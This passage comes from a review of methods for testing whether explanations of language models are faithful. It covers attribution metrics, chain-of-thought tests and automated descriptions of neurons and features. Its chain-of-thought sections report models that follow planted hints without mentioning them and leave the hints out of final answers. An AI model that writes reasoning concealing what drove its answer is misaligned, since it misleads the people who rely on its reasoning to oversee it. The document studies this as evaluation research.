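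Switching from deletion to infilling sometimes changed the verdict completely. The table gives win rates for attention.

| Model and task | Deletion | Infilling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| GPT-2, short film reviews | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, whether one sentence follows from another | 77.3% | 77.5% |

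Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate above 55% as positive evidence of faithfulness. Five of the 28 attention results moved from one side of that threshold to the other. Infilling usually gave higher win rates than deletion on long reviews, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long text damages it so much. The wording of the prompt also affected win rates. For GPT-2 on the sentence-pair task, gradients had a win rate of 14.7% with one prompt and 68.6% with another.

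These results make it hard to accept a single faithfulness score for an attribution method. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting scores from at least two ways of removing words and treating the gap between the scores as uncertainty. Scores are more convincing when they agree, as they do for Qwen in the table, though two flawed tests could still agree. Basu and Chakraborty also found no correlation between win rates and how well the chosen words matched those that people had marked as evidence, so checking for that match can't replace testing faithfulness.

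Raw scores can look very good when they aren't compared with scores for random selections. In a related experiment on the steps of written reasoning, Basu and Chakraborty compared ICE with ERASER-style scores in 120 setups. The two disagreed in 53, and in 49 of those the ERASER-style score was positive while the ICE score was not. Removing almost any part of the reasoning changed the output, so randomly chosen steps also scored well.

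### Testing the test

Random explanations can also serve to evaluate the metrics themselves. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, began with a contradiction. For the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", one metric ranked LIME's explanation best of four and sufficiency ranked it worst. They therefore defined the diagnosticity of a metric F as the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

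D(F) = P(F prefers u to v | u is more faithful than v)

Nobody knows for certain which of two explanations is more faithful, so the study used pairs in which it seemed safe to assume that one was. In each pair, u came from an established attribution method, such as LIME or integrated gradients, and v consisted of random scores. The study generated 8,000 pairs for each combination of model and dataset. The models were BERT and a simpler convolutional network. A metric that picked at random and never declared a tie would be correct on 50% of pairs.

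| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Share of words to delete before the answer changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Whether deleting the top word changes the answer | 8.1% | 10.5% |

The last metric did badly because deleting one word rarely changes the answer, which leaves most pairs tied. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best and needed only five runs of the model per explanation. Two correlation-based metrics came fairly close but needed 87 runs on average. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

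Even so, the best metrics scored random numbers above a real explanation about a quarter of the time. In those cases the metric may have been wrong, or the explanation may have been worse than random. Diagnosticity counts both as errors of the metric, on the assumption that established methods nearly always beat random scores. The ROAR and ICE results cast doubt on that assumption, as does the finding that some saliency maps (attributions drawn over an image) barely change when researchers randomise the model's weights. The test is also partly circular, because one of the established methods scores each word by deleting it and measuring the fall in probability, which is almost the same operation as comprehensiveness.

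Diagnosticity is better for rejecting a metric than for endorsing one. A metric that can't distinguish real explanations from random numbers is no use for comparing two real methods, but a metric that passes this test may still get the harder comparison wrong. The same approach works for explanations that models write themselves, given suitable pairs to compare.

### What attribution scores cannot guarantee

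Some attribution methods have attractive mathematical properties, which might seem to reduce the need for testing. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that two of these properties do not provide the guarantee that users often want. The properties are:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output on a baseline, such as an all-zero input or the training data.
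- Linearity: if the model just adds up separate functions of each input feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients, two of the most popular methods, have both. Suppose a user wants to know how the output responds to small changes in one feature, for example whether it rises or falls. The user applies some rule that turns the attribution into a verdict. The theorem states that for any such rule,

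specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often the rule correctly identifies each of the two possible behaviours, in the worst case over all models with that behaviour. No rule is guaranteed to beat a coin flip, which scores 0.5 on both.

An example with a single feature, whose baseline is 0 and current value is 10, shows why. Model A always outputs 0.5. Model B outputs 0.5 at 0, falls to 0.3 at 8, then climbs through 0.5 at 10 to 0.7 at 12. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 10 minus the output at 0, which is zero for both models. Yet near 10, B's output is very sensitive to the feature, while A's doesn't change. Turning B's curve upside down gives a third model with the same attribution, in which raising the feature from 10 lowers the output.

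The proof assumes that the baseline has some weight outside the small range the user cares about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. The theorem covers continuous inputs, but Bilodeau and colleagues say the same proof would work for discrete inputs with enough possible values.

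A worst-case theorem doesn't show how well the methods work on the networks people train in practice. In experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, but no text, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods, including plain gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method worked well on the images.

Despite the theorem, attribution scores can still be useful for some purposes. In the one-feature example, the score of zero correctly gives the effect of moving the feature all the way to the baseline. A method could therefore do well on an erasure test, which removes words entirely, and still mislead someone who wants to know about a small change of wording. If the clinic wants to know whether "chest discomfort" would get the same priority as "chest pain", it should change the words and run the model again.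 Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct query in general, though it can take many runs. In one of their examples, reliably detecting sensitivity to ten features takes about 20,000.

### Faithfulness as agreement plus validity

In the 2026 paper on Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues build both of these difficulties into a definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful only relative to a model, a set of interventions and a tolerance ξ, and it has to meet two conditions:

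- Agreement: the scores predict the effect of each intervention to within ξ.
- Validity: the model's training included inputs or internal states like those the interventions produce, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

If an attribution's scores imply that hiding a word will lower the answer's logit by 2.0 and the measured fall is 1.8, the two agree within a tolerance of 0.3. The attribution still fails on validity if the model never saw hidden words in training. By these criteria, gradients usually fail on agreement, because they measure the effect of tiny changes and people want to know about large ones. Deletion tests fail on validity, because they remove words in a way the model didn't see in training.

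Madsen and colleagues blame ordinary training, which rewards good predictions but gives the model no reason to respond sensibly to a missing word, so no method applied later can count on a sensible response. They also argue that equally accurate models can produce contradictory attributions for the same input, so even a faithful explanation depends partly on which model training happened to produce. They therefore want developers to build the conditions into training. Steerling-8B was trained to reconstruct texts in which a mask symbol replaced a random share of the tokens, from none to all of them, so masked text is familiar to it. Earlier work by Madsen achieved something similar by fine-tuning an existing model on masked text.

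This answers the objection about unfamiliar text well, but it creates a problem for anyone who needs to audit a model already in use. Basu and Chakraborty object that a related method, F-Fidelity, fine-tunes a model on altered inputs before testing explanations of it, so the result describes the fine-tuned model rather than the deployed one the auditor wants to know about.

Masked training doesn't guarantee that the scores agree with the measured effect of masking either. Steerling-8B's score for a token is the change in the logit when a mask replaces that token, so the two automatically agree when one token is masked, but they may not when several are. Suppose that masking "great" alone lowers the logit for "positive" by 0.2, and so does masking "liked" alone, because either word is enough. The scores add up to a fall of 0.4, but masking both words might lower the logit by 3, so someone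 would still have to mask both and measure the change.

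## Testing explanations that a model writes about itself

A language model can explain its reasoning before or after it answers. Suppose the clinic's model marks a message urgent and the doctor then asks why. The explanation comes too late to have influenced the label, so it can only be a report of what determined the label, and it is unfaithful if that report is wrong.

A model writes its chain of thought before the answer and uses it as input when producing the answer, so the chain of thought can be part of the cause. But the answer may have been settled before the first step appeared, in which case the steps would not affect it. The steps may also omit something that influenced the answer, such as the signature "Sent from my phone" in the prompt, or support a different answer from the one the model gives.

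Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to think at length before answering. These models produce a long reasoning trace and a shorter final answer. Researchers test these texts by changing something and checking whether the text and the answer respond as they should.

### Planting a hint

In the best-known test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they conclude that the hint influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

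faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 and found that models often followed such cues without mentioning them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cues it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. Five kinds of written hint changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of those cases. The rate varied widely with the type of hint. It was 79.4% when the answer had supposedly been obtained through unauthorised access, 53.9% when it was presented as a professor's opinion, and 35.5% when the hint claimed that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation.

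The rates also depend on how researchers define an acknowledgement. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), compared three methods on the same data and found that the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. One method uses Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depends on the hint. Another searches for keywords such as "professor" and sends only the texts without a match to a panel of three models. The table gives both methods' results for five of the models, along with a simpler keyword count for the trace and the final answer.

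| Model | Faithful, Claude judge | Faithful, keywords then panel | Keyword in trace | Keyword in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other. The methods probably disagree about traces that mention the professor's opinion, set it aside and then argue for C on other grounds. A keyword search counts these as acknowledgements, while a judge looking for reliance on the hint may not. Higher acknowledgement rates therefore don't establish that models have become more candid since 2025. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with the earlier figure of 39%,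 and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

The last two columns show that people who read only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint. Across all 12 models, keywords appeared in about 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that a hint almost never appears in the answer without also appearing in the trace. Young describes the gap as suppression, though a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

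Some of the switches to C may also have been unrelated to the hint. Young ran each question once with each hint and once without. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating single runs as conclusive, because a model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. Young used settings meant to make the output repeatable, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

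A more serious limitation is that the test covers only the influence that researchers planted. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write more faithful reasoning. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) report in *Would this change your answer?* that the method gained 35 percentage points in a hint setting but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. Stronger models may also stop being influenced by hints, leaving researchers few influenced answers to examine. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this the vanishing signal problem.

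### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the reasoning

If the chain of thought produced the answer, damaging it should change the answer. Lanham and colleagues tried several kinds of damage in 2023, and Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, still use four:

- Early Answering: cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer at once.
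- Filler Tokens: replace the reasoning with meaningless symbols, such as dots.
- Adding Mistakes: put an error into one step and let the model continue from there.
- Paraphrasing: reword the first part and let the model continue. Here the answer should stay the same, because the meaning has.

When a test alters a model's written reasoning and the answer stays the same, the result is hard to interpret. The model may not have relied on the reasoning, or the question may have been easy enough to answer correctly without it. If the test added a mistake, the model may have corrected it, as a careful reasoner would.

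Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, reduce this ambiguity by choosing tasks in which the intermediate text determines the answer exactly. In one of them, a model grades a chemistry answer by filling in a true/false rubric and then adding up the points. They calculate two scores:

F_ID = share of cases where the answer follows from the model's own rubric

F_Strong = share of cases where this is true and the new answer also follows from the rubric after researchers edit it

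Suppose the rubric has items worth 2, 3 and 1 points. The model marks the first two true and gives a grade of 5. The researchers then change the second item to false and ask for the grade again. The correct grade is now 2, but the model may still give 5. Suppose the grade matches the model's own rubric for nine students out of ten, and the model also follows the edited rubric for two of those nine. Then F_ID is 0.9 and F_Strong is 0.2. The rubric looked like the basis for the grades, but editing it did not have the right effect for most students.

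Qwen3-235B scored 0.74 and 0.16 on a task where it traced a short program step by step and then gave the output. Across the 12 models, the gap between the two scores averaged about 20 percentage points on three of the four tasks and was smaller on the fourth. Models also tended to follow edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one, which is a problem for a teacher who wants to fix a rubric.

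Not all of these failures are clearly faults. A capable model can work out a program's output directly from the code, and an edited trace contradicts the code. Trusting the code seems reasonable when the prompt doesn't warn that the trace may have been changed. Somov and colleagues added such a warning, with mixed results. The strongest version raised F_Strong for Qwen-3 8B from 0.52 to 0.63 on the chemistry rubrics but lowered it from 0.31 to 0.21 on fact-checking.

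Having the model pass the rubric to an external tool that calculated the grade did reduce the gap, to below 0.03 in most cases. This is a good solution for the teacher, but the model no longer calculates the grade, so the result doesn't show that its own earlier grades depended on the rubric.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, apply a similar idea to free-form reasoning. They insert a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of a model's reasoning, as though the model had written it, and let the model continue. The model counts as faithful on that question if it meets two conditions:

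- Stance consistency: the reasoning, any explanation and the answer all support the same option, or the text openly identifies why it changes course. This must be true both with and without the inserted argument.
- Causal influence: the inserted argument changes the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its final answer.

Researchers inserted flawed arguments into the reasoning of 12 open models on 7,186 questions in seven subject areas. They scored only cases where the inserted argument disagreed with the model's original reasoning, and the outputs were unfaithful in 49.7% of these. Models were faithful about 70% of the time on legal questions, but 28% on mathematics and 24% on code. The most common failure was inconsistency after the insertion, for example when a model abandoned the flawed argument without identifying any flaw in it.

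Training seems to affect faithfulness more than model size does. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) reduced faithfulness from 60% to 46% in one model family and from 61% to 51% in another. Han and colleagues suggest that the rewards favour correct final answers and do little to discourage incoherent reasoning. After controlling for model and task, they found no significant relationship between accuracy and faithfulness.

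Under the causal influence condition, a model that spots the planted error, explains it and keeps its original answer counts as unfaithful, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed, even though it has reasoned well. Han and colleagues found that a lack of influence was a secondary cause of failure, so such cases probably don't explain most of the 49.7%. But the figure describes how models handle sabotaged reasoning, and the rate for undisturbed reasoning could be quite different.

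### Checking the reason against new answers

When a model explains an answer it has already given, damaging the explanation can't change the answer, so Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, instead ask for explanations that they can check by running the model again. In their example, Llama 2 rejects a candidate for a senior software job. They ask the model to edit the résumé, in five words or fewer, so that it would accept the candidate, and it changes a biology degree to one in computer science. They then submit the edited résumé in a new session, because in the old one the model might answer yes only because the conversation already contained the request for a yes. The explanation passes if the model now accepts the candidate.

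They also ask the model which words it could not answer without, replace those words with "[REDACTED]", and check whether it now answers "unknown". This test would expose the false explanation at the clinic. If the model names "chest pain" as the reason for marking a message urgent, the doctor can redact those words and leave the signature in place, and the model will still mark the message urgent.

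The models tested were released in 2023, and the results varied by model, task and type of explanation. On film reviews, Llama 2 did best with edits, Mistral with lists of important words and Falcon 40B with its own redactions. Madsen and colleagues treat a failed check as less informative than a passed one, because another prompt might have produced a faithful explanation. But even a passed check doesn't establish the model's original reason. The edited résumé shows that the degree can change the decision, but many other edits might have worked just as well.

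Counterfactual simulatability is a broader test, in which an observer uses the explanation to predict the model's answers to related questions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The observer, normally another language model, receives a question, the model's answer and an altered question. It predicts the model's answer to the altered question, first without the explanation and then with it. The first prediction serves as a baseline, so that the explanation doesn't get credit for predictions the observer could have made without it.

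Mayne and colleagues measure the improvement as a share of what was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. The questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas.

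Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that with equal numbers it would avoid taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

A model's own explanations also helped observers more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues see this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. A model's explanations and its later answers may instead draw on the same learned associations, which would make the explanations useful without any introspection.

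The score also depends on which altered questions researchers choose. At the clinic, the explanation "chest pain is urgent" would predict the model's answers perfectly if every test message ended with the phone signature. Mayne and colleagues use real records that differ from the original in at most two features. This keeps the altered cases realistic, but the test can only show the influence of features in the dataset.

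Karvonen and colleagues search for influences that nobody listed in advance. In their system, CHIVE, an AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, many of them to real users' prompts, and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The original names had apparently caused the error. Repeating each prompt 30 times also avoids relying on a single run.

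Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour. The training carried over to a new source of prompts and to planted hints, whereas training models to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results. The researchers acknowledge that predicting the effect of an edit is not useful in itself, because anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see the effect. An explanation is more useful when it reveals a cause the reader would not have thought to test.

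Most of these observers are language models, which may use an explanation differently than a doctor or customer would. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a version of the test with human users as well as models.

### Whether the metrics measure faithfulness

GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints at the second-highest rate of the 12 models in Young's hint test. In RFEval, which tests whether a model responds coherently to a planted argument, it was faithful only 27.5% of the time, the second-lowest rate of 12 models. "Faithfulness" in a headline may therefore refer to quite different things.

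In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) test the metrics by adapting the diagnosticity test that Chan and colleagues used for attributions. Their method, Causal Diagnosticity, creates pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations by editing facts that a model has learned. Suppose they edit a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then ask it whether the tower is in Europe. "Yes, because it is in Rome" should now be faithful and "Yes, because it is in Paris" unfaithful, although both support the same answer. As in the original test, diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which a metric ranks the faithful explanation above the unfaithful one.

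*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* compares metrics on four tasks: fact-checking, analogies, counting objects and questions that require several facts. Filler Tokens did best overall, but performance varied by task and model. In an earlier version of the paper, the diagnosticity of Filler Tokens on fact-checking was 0.82 for a Qwen model and 0.28 for a Gemma model, where 0.5 is chance. Metrics that measure how far the answer's probability moves generally did better than those that record only whether the answer changed. For the Qwen model on fact-checking, the yes-or-no version of Filler Tokens scored 0.01 instead of 0.82, presumably because nearly all the pairs tied.

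This answer key is reliable only if the edits worked. The earlier version checks whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to its rival. It nearly always did on fact-checking, but less than half the time on analogies, so some of the poor scores may reflect failed edits. Zaman and Srivastava also used mostly synthetic explanations, because the models' own explanations often didn't mention the edited fact.

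Sun and colleagues train a model to score well on one metric and check whether its scores on the others also rise. Across three small models and two datasets, training on one of the four damage tests improved the score on another in 96 of 144 comparisons. Unrelated metrics would presumably have improved about half the time, so the tests have something in common, but not much. Training on Adding Mistakes lowered the Paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases, which makes some sense because the first test rewards a model for reacting to changes in its reasoning and the second rewards it for staying steady.

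The most consistent improvements came from training on a test that changes the model's weights instead of its text. Researchers make the model unlearn the knowledge in a reasoning step and see whether its answer changes. Training on this test improved scores on the text-based metrics in 47 of 55 comparisons. Sun and colleagues recommend the test as a training target but don't claim it is the correct measure of faithfulness.

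### What the text can leave out

If removing or editing a chain of thought changes the answer in the expected way, the text influenced the answer, but the test doesn't show why the model wrote that text. Suppose the phone signature leads the clinic's model to write that the patient's pain "sounds acute", and that sentence leads it to mark the message urgent. Cutting the sentence changes the label, so the reasoning passes the test, but a doctor who reads it won't learn that the signature affected the label. Simulatability has a similar limit, because an explanation can predict answers well without describing the computation that produces them.

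In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the missing causes inside the model. They run it with and without a chain of thought and use a sparse autoencoder to find the features active at the answer in both runs. They then ablate these shared features in the run without the chain of thought and measure how far the answer's probability falls. It fell much further than when they ablated the same number of randomly chosen features.

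But the amount of overlap predicted the size of the effect poorly. Cases with above-median overlap were only about 8% more likely than cases in general to show an above-median effect, so finding the same concepts active in both runs isn't enough. Some shared features that mattered to the answer also corresponded to concepts that the written reasoning never mentioned. That finding depends on the features' descriptions being accurate, which needs to be tested separately.

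## Testing descriptions of neurons and learned features

A modest language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and an SAE can have millions of features. These are too many for people to label by hand, so researchers have automated the work. They run the model on a large collection of text and save the passages on which a unit (a neuron or an SAE feature) fires most strongly. A language model reads those passages, with the firing tokens marked, and writes a short description such as "days of the week". Another language model then scores the description, usually without access to the passages used to write it.

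### Three ways to score a description

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. They scored each description by simulation, in which GPT-4 reads the description and some text and guesses how strongly the neuron fires on each token. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. Correlation ignores scale, so the score can be a perfect 1 even if every guess is double the real value. Later researchers have followed this scoring method. *NeuronScope* (2026), in which several AI agents revise the descriptions of neurons that respond to more than one thing, reports its improvement over earlier methods as a higher activation correlation.

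In detection, the scoring model receives a mix of passages and uses the description to pick out those on which the unit fires. The score depends heavily on which non-firing passages are included. Suppose a unit fires only on "Monday" but its description is "days of the week". Random passages rarely mention any day, so the description separates them from the firing passages almost perfectly. Including passages that mention Thursday would show that the description is too broad.

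A model can also write new passages that fit the description, and researchers then check whether the unit fires on them. This test would also expose the "Monday" mistake. It can't show that a description is too narrow, because the passages don't cover what the description leaves out.

Precision and recall measure these two kinds of error separately. Suppose 50 tokens in a test set fit the description. The unit fires on 40 of them and on 60 other tokens, so it fires on 100 tokens in all.

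precision = 40/50 = 0.8

recall = 40/100 = 0.4

The unit responds to 80% of the passages that fit the description, but fewer than half of all the passages it responds to fit the description. Newly written passages would have given an estimate of the first figure only.

### GPT-4's best descriptions under a stricter test

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured precision and recall for the descriptions with the highest original scores. They sampled 300 neurons from the top 0.6%, the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one in a sentence. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered it.

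Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, averaged 0.56, while descriptions paired with random neurons got 0. One neuron described as responding to days of the week did not fire on a sentence about Thursday but did fire on one about Philadelphia. Within this top group, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so it didn't help to find the better descriptions.

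A description can get a near-perfect simulation score and still be half wrong. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a neuron that fires only on "2000" is described as "year 2000 and 2001". Simulation used ten passages per neuron, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. If 1% of the passages in the corpus contain "2001", there is about a 5% chance that any of the five random passages does, so the error would usually go unnoticed.

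The stricter test may be too strict, because it counts any activation above zero as firing, while Bills and colleagues meant their descriptions to cover the strongest activations. It can also be unclear what a description covers. More than 30% of them contain the phrase "related to", and "mentions of pizza and related food items" may or may not include lasagne. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language.

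Their test also has a causal part, which checks whether the model uses the neurons for the concept in the description. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". The researchers replace a neuron's activation on this prompt with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change to "2001".

No single neuron changed the model's behaviour in this way on any task the researchers tried, so they swapped groups. They ranked the neurons by how confidently GPT-4 had matched them to a concept, such as numbers or locations, and swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on. On most tasks these groups did about as well as random groups of the same size. Only the groups chosen using descriptions that mentioned numbers did better.

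Groups of neurons that fired on the relevant words and little else had a much larger effect. In the first layer, swapping the top 20% of neurons by this measure produced 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. The comparison somewhat favoured these neurons because the researchers picked them using the test inputs. Still, it shows that the layer held the information and that the written descriptions were a poor guide to which neurons held it.

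### What makes a unit fire and what it adds

Even a perfect description of when a neuron fires doesn't explain how the neuron affects the model. The MLP's first matrix determines how strongly the neuron fires, and the second determines the vector it adds to the residual stream. If someone replaced the second matrix with random numbers, the neuron would fire exactly as before on any given text, but its effect on the model would be completely different. Its description would still get the same score from simulation, detection or newly written passages.

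*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, gives the example of neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neuron adds the token "John" when a prompt concerns either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automated description doesn't mention John. That description comes from a database covering every neuron in the model, published by Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. Using automated metrics, they rate its descriptions as similar in quality to a human expert's. Someone who saw only the input passages would find software in one and scripture in another, and might well conclude that the neuron has no single meaning.

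Shone and Dunlap therefore studied what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. They used a tool called the J-lens to interpret the neurons' output vectors, and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with the older finding that single neurons fire on unrelated inputs, since the "John" neuron fires on such inputs but adds the same name each time. The 1% figure depends on how accurately the J-lens interprets the vectors and on what counts as unrelated.

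SAE features can also be described by the inputs that activate them or by their effects on the model's output. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) presents an open-source pipeline with five new scoring techniques. It reports a feature that makes the model write words associated with reputation, but found no simple description of the inputs that activate it.

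*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tests two ways of describing a feature by its effect on the model's output. Researchers can amplify the feature and record which tokens become more likely, or multiply its direction by the unembedding and list the tokens with the highest values. The second is quicker but shows only the feature's direct effect on the logits, which may be a small part of what a feature in an early layer does. In steering tests, these output-based descriptions captured a feature's effects better than descriptions based on inputs. Combining the two kinds gave the best results on both input and output tests. The output-based descriptions also helped to find activating inputs for features that researchers had considered "dead" because nothing seemed to activate them.

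In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons using both sides and tested them for detection and steering. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When added as steering vectors, they changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

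### Neuron descriptions that agents test by experiment

In the same month, the interpretability company Goodfire published a more favourable assessment of neuron descriptions, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks (the experts) on each token. AI agents ran experiments on a neuron before describing it, and the researchers then scored the descriptions in several ways.

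In the detection test, a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time, but the comparison passages were random text, which makes the task fairly easy, as in the "Monday" example.

The simulation test is more informative than a correlation because it measures how much the errors affect the model. The researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its activations with ones simulated from the description, which reversed 73% of the restorable damage. For example, if ablation did 100 units of damage and at most 80 were restorable, the simulation would have reversed about 58. The result applies to strong activations, which the descriptions predict best.

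In the last test, a model used the descriptions to write text that made the neurons fire more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify what makes the neurons fire most strongly, but other inputs may also make them fire.

Focusing on strong activations leaves out most of the model's activity, so Tigges and colleagues tested how much the weaker activations matter. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each pass raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) by only 2.9%. If GPT-2 XL is similar, some of the recall errors that Huang and colleagues counted may have involved activations too weak to matter.

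Other models seem to depend on more of their neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed 23 open models the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each had to keep. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B kept 7.8% of the neurons in its chosen experts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased, but the number of neurons rose, and the largest model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Even if every neuron's description is correct, a reader would have to go through many of them to understand one prediction.

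Joshi and colleagues point out that automated descriptions can score well even on random structure, so high scores also need to be compared with scores from a system that has nothing to describe.

### Models that put activations into words

Instead of labelling individual units, some newer methods use a verbaliser, a language model that receives another model's activations and writes about them in ordinary language. Patchscopes does this without training by inserting one activation into a prompt such as "The name of the city is" and letting the model continue. *LatentQA* instead trains a model to answer open-ended questions about activations.

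The main worry is that the verbaliser only reconstructs the text the model was reading. At the clinic, a verbaliser might report that the model is thinking about a possible heart attack, but it could have recovered the words "chest pain" from the activations and supplied the medical knowledge itself. The doctor doesn't need a verbaliser to recover those words, because they are already in the message.

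Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for this with a baseline in which a language model received the original text and the question but no activations. The questions came from earlier work on verbalisers and asked for facts such as the currency of the United States. With Llama 3.1 8B, the text-only model and the trained verbaliser both averaged 64% correct, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral 8B, the text-only model averaged 68%, compared with 61% for the trained verbaliser and 27% for Patchscopes. A verbaliser could therefore do well on this benchmark without using any information about the model beyond its input.

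The researchers next trained models on biographies of invented people, so that a target model would contain information its verbaliser lacked. In one version, each person's attributes matched the stereotypes for their name. Another shuffled the attributes, and a third used invented people with invented attributes. The table gives accuracy on each person's country of origin.

| Method | Matching attributes | Shuffled | Made-up |
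|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 36% | 2% | 0% |
| Patchscopes | 17% | 9% | 0% |
| Trained verbaliser | 72% | 3% | 0% |

The collapse after shuffling suggests that the verbaliser was inferring countries from names, which would make the 72% score misleading on its own. When it read activations from the model trained on shuffled biographies, its answers fitted the original facts better than the shuffled ones the model had learned. The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence, because a verbaliser may be unable to produce an unfamiliar invented word.

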